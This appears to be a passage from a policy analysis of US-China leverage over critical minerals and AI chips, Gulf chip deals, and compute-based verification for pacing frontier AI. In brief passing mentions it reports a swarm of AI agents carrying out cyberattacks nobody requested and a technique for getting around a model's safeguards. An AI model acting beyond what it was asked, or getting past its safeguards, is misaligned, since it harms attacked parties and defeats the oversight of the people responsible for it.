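China suspended its controls on foreign-made goods on 7 November 2025, before they were due to start on 1 December, so nobody found out how well they would work. Trump had threatened an extra 100% tariff in response to the controls, then met Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of October and agreed a truce. China suspended the October rules and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for a year, and the United States suspended its new ownership rule and cut some tariffs. The licensing requirements of April 2025 stayed in force, though China began giving selected exporters general licences that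 covered repeated sales.

### Gallium as a test

The United States imported all of its primary gallium, and 99% of the world's supply came from China, which had banned gallium sales to the United States. American imports of gallium metal still rose from 11,000 kilograms in 2024 to about 25,000 in 2025. Canada and Japan, which mainly recover gallium from manufacturing scrap, had become more important suppliers.

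Imports exceeded consumption by about 6,000 kilograms, but manufacturers' reported stocks stayed at 3,400 kilograms, roughly nine weeks' use. Traders or other buyers were probably building stocks that the USGS survey does not cover.

Prices rose for all three banned metals. The figures below are annual averages from Schnebele, Klochko and Tolcin (2026), in *Germanium*:

| Metal | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Rise over two years |
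|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, US imports, per kg | $365 | $439 | $580 | 59% |
| Germanium metal, Europe, per kg | $1,392 | $1,991 | $4,100 | 195% |
| Antimony, per pound | $5.49 | $10.24 | $25 | 355% |

China's market share did not predict these price increases well. Antimony's price rose most, though China produces a smaller share of it than of the others. The gallium figure may also understate the shortage, because an average of import values includes metal bought under older contracts. By June 2026 the American price of gallium was approaching $3,000, apparently per kilogram, according to Newmoney's *Γάλλιο* (2026). At that price, a year's supply for the whole country would cost $57 million. Users could easily afford this, but they would suffer much more if they could not get the metal.

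In *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions*, Nassar and colleagues (2024) estimated that harm for the USGS. They calculated how much metal would remain and at what price, then used a computer to find the smallest change in production across American industries that would fit the reduced supply. They counted only the part of each industry that uses the metal. If China stopped its net exports of gallium to every country, American GDP would fall by $3.1 billion (range $1.7 billion to $8.2 billion). Adding germanium brought the loss to $3.4 billion. That is about 0.01% of the US economy, but more than 200 times what the country paid for its gallium imports in 2025.

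Makers of semiconductor devices would bear more than 40% of the loss, according to Semiconductor Today. The model predicted that a total ban would raise the price of germanium by 26% (Metal Tech News, 2024), but the price has nearly tripled without one. Nassar and colleagues had warned that both markets were small and opaque.

The American workaround depends on other countries still getting Chinese gallium, since their factories produce much of the scrap. China can restrict that supply too. Its exports of gallium metal to other countries fell from more than 15 tonnes in October 2025 to three kilograms in April 2026.

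Gallium production outside China is growing slowly. The Greek company Metlen plans to start recovering gallium at its aluminium complex in 2027 and to reach 50 tonnes a year by 2028, according to Move the Needle's *Europe can produce gallium. Who will buy it?* (2026). An American technology company has already contracted for 12.5 tonnes of that annual output, which would meet two thirds of current American demand. The US government has put $29.9 million into a demonstration plant in Louisiana, and companies have announced projects in Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan and South Korea.

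Chinese refineries have about 700 tonnes of unused gallium capacity, 14 times Metlen's planned output. If Beijing let them sell freely, prices could fall below what a new producer needs, as they did after 2012. Metlen therefore wants long-term contracts, but European customers have been reluctant to sign them. Each pause in China's restrictions weakens the case for paying extra for gallium from elsewhere.

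### Beijing's response to the November 2026 chip rule

The truce rested partly on an unwritten bargain that Washington would hold off on new technology controls and China would keep exporting critical minerals (Stan, 2026, *China weighs response to US chip curbs before Trump summit*). Neither side kept to it fully. American officials complained that magnets were arriving too slowly, and in June 2026 China put ten more US companies on its export control list (Seth, 2026, *US-China rare earth clash 2.0*).

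On 16 November, BIS issued its rule on rented compute and shipments to five countries. The next day, China's commerce ministry asked for talks and said that "if the US persists, China will take countermeasures" (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*). The foreign ministry condemned American "long-arm jurisdiction" (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit*). China had drafted rules with a similar extraterritorial reach a year earlier.

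Beijing could have retaliated by letting its pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban expire on 27 November. On 24 November it instead extended the pause to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that a separate ban on sales to American military users remained. A week before the chip rule came out, China had already extended its pause on the October rare-earth rules to 10 January.

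Observers explain this restraint differently. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, called it goodwill in Global Times but told The Straits Times that China still had "many options". Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thinks Beijing had already planned the extension but may have announced it early as a message to Trump. Trump had just pressed Nvidia to reinstate Jensen Huang, who favours selling chips to China, as chief executive. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University rejects the idea that China was rewarding Huang's return. He says it is keeping the AI dispute separate from the truce while retaining a "re-escalation switch".

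Xi also has domestic reasons for calm, because a party leadership congress is due in 2027. The simplest explanation for the extension may be administrative, since the new date falls close to the end of the wider truce, as analysts point out in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

China may have chosen the length of the extension to simplify the schedule or to give itself time to wait. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February to get American licences, three weeks after China's pause runs out. Beijing can therefore see how BIS treats early applications before deciding. It may also be in less of a hurry because it already discourages domestic purchases of Nvidia chips.

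The extension was also a smaller concession than it looked, because exporters still needed licences and Beijing could let almost nothing through while the ban was suspended. Because of the licence requirement, China had shipped no gallium metal to the United States during the first year of the pause. It approved the first shipment around the time Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, but this was less than a tonne, under three weeks' supply for American manufacturers.

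### Comparing the two sides' leverage

China's leverage over gallium and American leverage over AI chips look similar by market share but differ in almost every other way.

| Measure | Advanced chips and chipmaking machines | Gallium |
|---|---|---|
| Share of supply | TSMC has about 90% of leading-edge manufacturing, ASML all EUV machines | China has 99% of primary output |
| Time to replace | Chinese EUV machines may make chips by 2028 to 2030, with volume production later | About three years for Metlen's plant, from announcement to full output |
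| Target's stocks | Foreign HBM, probably running out in 2026 | About nine weeks' use at American manufacturers |
| Sales lost by the sender | About $8 billion in one quarter for the H20 alone, by Nvidia's estimate | At most about $15 million a year |

Gallium supply is more concentrated by country than HBM supply, scoring about 9,800 on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index compared with 7,200. But any large alumina refinery can add gallium recovery with known technology, whereas nobody outside ASML has made an EUV machine that works in a factory.

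China loses almost no revenue by withholding gallium, so it can keep doing so for years. But a long cut-off would also hurt China, because it would give new producers the contracts they lack now. The United States and its allies lose far more in sales from their own restrictions, but they have less reason to fear that China will soon replace the most advanced machines.

Chinese restrictions on materials take effect faster than American restrictions on chips. Accelerators keep running for years after a ban, while a factory uses up its gallium or magnets and has to buy more. China can hurt American manufacturers within weeks, but it could lose most of its leverage over gallium by the end of the decade. Its leverage over heavy rare earths will probably last longer because separating them is harder.

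Stockpiles could shorten the time the United States is exposed. In 2023 the Defense Department held germanium but no gallium, according to United Nations University. The department has since begun buying more minerals, including $245 million of antimony (Langford, 2026). A year's supply of gallium would cost only $11 million at the 2025 import price, though buying it all at once would push the price up.

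### AI developers or everyone else

A Chinese export ban on gallium or germanium would probably not stop frontier developers from getting chips. Their suppliers need little of either metal and could outbid most other buyers. Military contractors have fewer alternatives. Schnebele reports that gallium semiconductors have no effective substitute in many defence uses.

Rare earths are a more serious risk to AI because chipmaking tools use them in magnets. TSMC said in December 2026 that a lack of tools was holding back its output, so a delay at a toolmaker would eventually mean fewer accelerators. Beijing could also revive the October 2025 rules and refuse licences for leading-edge chips in particular. That would hurt China as well, because its phone makers buy chips from TSMC and its foundries buy tools from ASML, Tokyo Electron and others.

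Mineral controls mostly hurt industries that have little to do with AI. Carmakers employ far more people than AI developers do, and they can't run an assembly line without the magnets in small motors, as the shutdowns of 2025 showed. The shortage of Nexperia's cheap chips later that year confirmed how much carmakers depend on inexpensive parts. China chose its targets well by Hirschman's test, which is how much political power the losers have at home. A magnet shortage lets China put pressure on American chip policy through companies and workers who gain nothing from that policy.

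China's pressure has worked only sometimes. In 2025 Washington gave up its restriction on design software, allowed H20 sales and suspended its ownership rule, all during negotiations in which China withheld rare earths or threatened to. In November 2026 Washington tightened chip controls again while its access to Chinese minerals was still uncertain.

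## What states can use chip leverage to achieve

A government that can withhold chips may want to slow a rival, earn money or concessions, set conditions on buyers, or limit AI development everywhere. These aims conflict. The United States can't charge China for chips it refuses to sell, and a buyer has little reason to follow the conditions unless it expects more chips.

### Slowing China or charging it

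American export controls have left China with less compute, though it is unclear how much they have held back its models. Anthropic argues for keeping the controls, saying that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander the large lead in compute that the controls helped give them. Denying China chips suits this aim because it doesn't require Beijing's agreement.

Chip leverage is less effective for raising revenue. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called the government's 25% share of H200 sales "pay-to-play" in *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). If all 879,868 chips that BIS had approved for China by May 2026 were H200s, and each sold for an assumed $30,000, the government would collect only about $6.6 billion, roughly what it spends in eight hours. Chatham House's more basic objection to the earlier 15%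 share, in *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025), was that a levy does nothing to reduce the security risk of the sale.

Chips might be worth more as a bargaining tool, but the H200 decision is a poor example. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that Trump won a trade truce from Xi Jinping in October 2025 without offering chips, then allowed H200 sales to China six weeks later and seemed to get nothing in return. The H20 decision in July 2025 is a better example, since Washington may have made it in exchange for rare-earth magnets.

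### The Gulf agreements

Chips give the United States more influence over countries that want to build data centres but have no chip industry. CNAS (2025) described nondemocratic countries with capital, energy and flexible regulation that were trying to build frontier-scale data centres, while slow permits and limited power held back construction in America. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using chips as leverage in talks with such countries.

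In May 2025 Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Press reports soon described a preliminary agreement on chips for the UAE, and the Commerce Department authorised sales to state-backed companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia that November. Qatar has since received an allowance too, according to iFynx's *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), though the US government has not published all the details.

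| Country | Chips allowed | Who gets them |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Up to 500,000 a year under the preliminary agreement | About a fifth for the Emirati company G42, the rest for American companies |
| Saudi Arabia | The equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s | Humain, a state-owned AI company |
| Qatar | Up to 300,000 through 2028 | 100,000 for Qai, a state-backed company, and 200,000 for American-run data centres |

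The UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it built at home, and to tighten its rules against diverting American technology. Washington issued the first licences under the agreement in October 2025, after the UAE had made firm investment plans. The next month, Saudi Arabia raised its promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. Such totals usually include projects that investors would have backed anyway, so they are weak evidence of what chip leverage achieved.

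The security terms are better evidence of chip leverage, because the prospect of chips changed G42's conduct. To get American technology, G42 agreed to remove Huawei's equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Humain's chief executive has also said that the company will not buy from Huawei.

Conditions on chip sales are easier to check in the Gulf than in China. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the 2026 policy on sales to China requires exporters to document who will use the chips, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access, but end use inside China is very difficult to verify. American companies were to run most of the data centres in the UAE, so they would be able to see who was using the chips.

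In July 2026 the United States gave up part of its control over the UAE. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the Emirati government, G42 and other approved companies no longer needed licences for advanced chips. The Commerce Department cited the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, and The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* described the change as a reward. But the UAE had its own reasons to oppose Iran and might have helped anyway. Washington could restore the licence requirement, but doing so would publicly downgrade an ally.

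Deliveries have been much smaller than the headline numbers. Microsoft said it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE by early 2025 and received licences that September for 60,400 more. Together they have about the computing power of 26,000 H100s, a sixth of what a 90-day training run the size of Grok 4's would need. G42's main project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster within a planned five-gigawatt campus. In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still reported that the first 200 megawatts were due to start operating that year. Saudi deliveries are harder to trace.

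The hosts gain influence as the sites grow. If servers and cooling double the power each chip needs, 200 megawatts can run about 71,000 B300s, and OpenAI could probably move that work elsewhere. Five gigawatts could run 1.8 million, or about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, which is more than ChinaTalk estimated for all Chinese developers in spring 2026. A host controls the land, electricity and staff visas, so a developer with that much compute in Abu Dhabi would hesitate to offend its government. MGX, an Emirati state-backed fund, has also invested in OpenAI and xAI.

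The Gulf states that host data centres remain exposed too. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) describes the region's plans as a huge bet on Nvidia. A government that seized a data centre would get chips that work for years but no replacements or technical support. War is another risk, although Nvidia said in October that its plans for the region had not changed (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*).

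### Chips as a way to limit everyone

Some researchers want governments to use chips to limit AI development everywhere, including at home. Sastry, Heim and colleagues set out the reasoning in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Anyone can copy a model's weights or a new training method, but chips are physical objects that sit in large buildings and use a lot of power. Governments can count the chips and estimate how much computation they can do. Governments can also deny chips to a particular user, because so few companies make them.

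A state that slows its AI development alone may let a rival take the lead, so each side would want to check that the other is slowing down too. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* compares this with nuclear arms control, in which inspections let the two sides cooperate without relying on trust alone. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia could each make 18 inspections a year. Those inspections covered hundreds of missiles and bombers, while an AI agreement would cover millions of chips.

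Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody may train a model with more than 5×10²⁶ operations without outside safety tests. They could check it roughly like this:

1. Each state declares its AI chips by serial number, owner and location.
2. Inspectors compare the declarations with factory records. TSMC knows how many wafers it has processed, and the memory makers know how many stacks of high-bandwidth memory they have shipped.
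3. Inspectors visit data centres, choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips.
4. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. This is a short number computed from the weights, and nobody can work backwards from it to the model.
5. Developers keep records of their training runs. Inspectors repeat short stretches of a run and check that the resulting weights match the fingerprints.

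The last two steps come from Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Repeating a thousandth of a run of 5×10²⁶ operations would take 5×10²³, nearly as much as DeepMind used to train the whole Chinchilla model. A frontier developer could afford this, though it is expensive. A harder problem is that chips can round numbers slightly differently each time, so an honest developer's weights may not match when the calculation is repeated unless the developer controls it very carefully.

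Random checks would work well on declared chips. If a country declared a million B300s and a forbidden run used 64,000 of them, inspectors who read the records of 50 randomly chosen chips would have a 96% chance of finding at least one used in that run (1 − 0.936⁵⁰).

Undeclared chips are the bigger weakness. Nvidia's output for 2026 is about 23 million H100-equivalents, so a 1% error in the factory records could leave 230,000 unaccounted for, more than the 162,000 the example run needs for 90 days. Smuggled chips could also go undeclared. A site for the run would be hard to hide, since 162,000 H100s with servers and cooling would draw more than 200 megawatts. A developer might split the run among smaller sites, though this would slow it somewhat.

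*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) identified six largely independent ways to verify compliance, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. If one failed, another might still catch a violation. But the paper also found that developers had yet to build or thoroughly test many of the necessary tools, so states could not rely on them soon.

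The Institute for Progress reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers called on the US government to prepare for internationally coordinated "pacing" of automated AI research. It recommends that the US use its talks with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes develop the verification technology together.

### The companies' own proposals

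In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the frontier in three steps. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for acting now. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. The steps were:

- Developers give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
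- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Later that month, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

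OpenAI's proposals came in November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a shared measure for industry-wide limits, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity comes directly from the loss, the score for how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^loss

Developers would promise not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A model with a loss of 2 has a perplexity of about 7.4, meaning it is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that each step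 up would require safeguards first.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December by publishing the company's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss measures only the first stage of training, so a developer could stay within the limit while still making its model more capable through reinforcement learning.

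Chip supply plays little part in these plans. The companies would measure their models and let outsiders check, neither of which requires control over TSMC or Nvidia. Chips matter mainly in dealings with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes that developers report how they allocate their compute.

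Measuring compute could still help, because it would count the reinforcement learning that loss does not capture. But compute becomes a less reliable measure as developers learn to do more with the same chips. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute for that reason. A limit based on both compute and perplexity would be harder to get around than a limit based on either alone.

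Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to any self-regulation by the industry and notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race when it proposed slowing it. Outside evaluators would reduce that problem, but only if they could publish unfavorable findings without the company's approval. An agreement that governments enforced through the chip supply would leave less to the companies' discretion, but it would take much longer to set up.

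### Would limits on chips hold?

A ban on new chips would do little about the millions already in use, but inspections could cover those too. Most older chips could not record fingerprints, so inspectors would have to attach monitoring devices to the servers or network cables.

Better algorithms would also weaken any fixed limit on training compute, because developers could do more without exceeding it. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they don't know how fast. If the compute needed for a given result halves every 5 to 14 months, the right limit after two years would be between 4% and 30% of the original. At 4%, a developer could reach the limit in 90 days with about 6,500 H100s, and far more companies have that many. Still, new dangers should usually appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Control over chips is therefore better suited to slowing the leaders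 than to stopping everyone else from eventually catching up.

China would also have to join, because an agreement covering only TSMC's chips would miss those that SMIC makes for Huawei. American controls make Chinese consent harder to get. Washington has spent four years trying to hold China back, so Beijing has good reason to see inspectors as spies. China's internet regulator already suspected backdoors in the H20.

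Supporters of controls think pressure could help the United States reach an AI deal with China. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington should threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. This could plausibly work only if China believes the pressure will end once it agrees. The United States already withholds its best chips, so it may have more to gain by offering them than by threatening to withhold others. But chips sold under a deal would keep working if the deal collapsed.

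Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that supporting export controls was compatible with worrying about a race, because he feared what would happen if the United States and China were equally matched. A country with a comfortable lead can slow down without losing it. But it could also keep going, and China has no assurance that the United States would slow down. Some cooperation is still possible, since the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

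Control over chips would also give its holder enormous power. If every accelerator needed a digital permit from Washington to keep running, an American president could shut down another country's hospitals and banks along with its AI developers. Washington has already met resistance to much weaker controls. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that countries subject to the Biden administration's caps would resent depending on Washington's goodwill. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the current American controls partly to the idea of governing AI through compute, so states have already used that idea against a rival.

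One safeguard would require several governments, for example four out of seven, to approve any shutdown. Another would let inspectors check chips without giving anyone the ability to turn them off. The second is safer, but it leaves enforcement to ordinary means such as refusing to sell more chips. Neither would help a small country if the large ones agreed among themselves.

### Power over a developer at home

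In June 2026 the United States showed that it can act against one of its own developers much faster than it could by cutting off chips. On 10 June, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the government to have the power to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Two days later, the government used export controls against Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

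A US government order barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched the models off for all customers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

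Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the technique had found only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard elsewhere would stop nearly all new releases. It still supported a power to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns.

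By 27 June the government had partly lifted the ban and was choosing which companies could use the models. Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* that OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to let the government screen users of OpenAI's new model. According to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the Commerce Department removed the remaining restrictions on 30 June after a review.

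The same department controls chip exports, but the two powers work differently. The order took effect the same day, applied to only two models, and needed no help from Taiwan or the Netherlands. If Washington had instead stopped Anthropic from getting new chips, the company could have kept serving both models on chips it already leased. But the order was open to abuse, because officials could impose it by letter without giving detailed reasons.

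The order restricted who could use the models but did not forbid Anthropic from training their successors. A government that wanted to stop training would need a different order, and inspectors to check that the company obeyed. The US government could send inspectors to a data centre in Texas under American law, but it would need China's permission to send them to one in Inner Mongolia.
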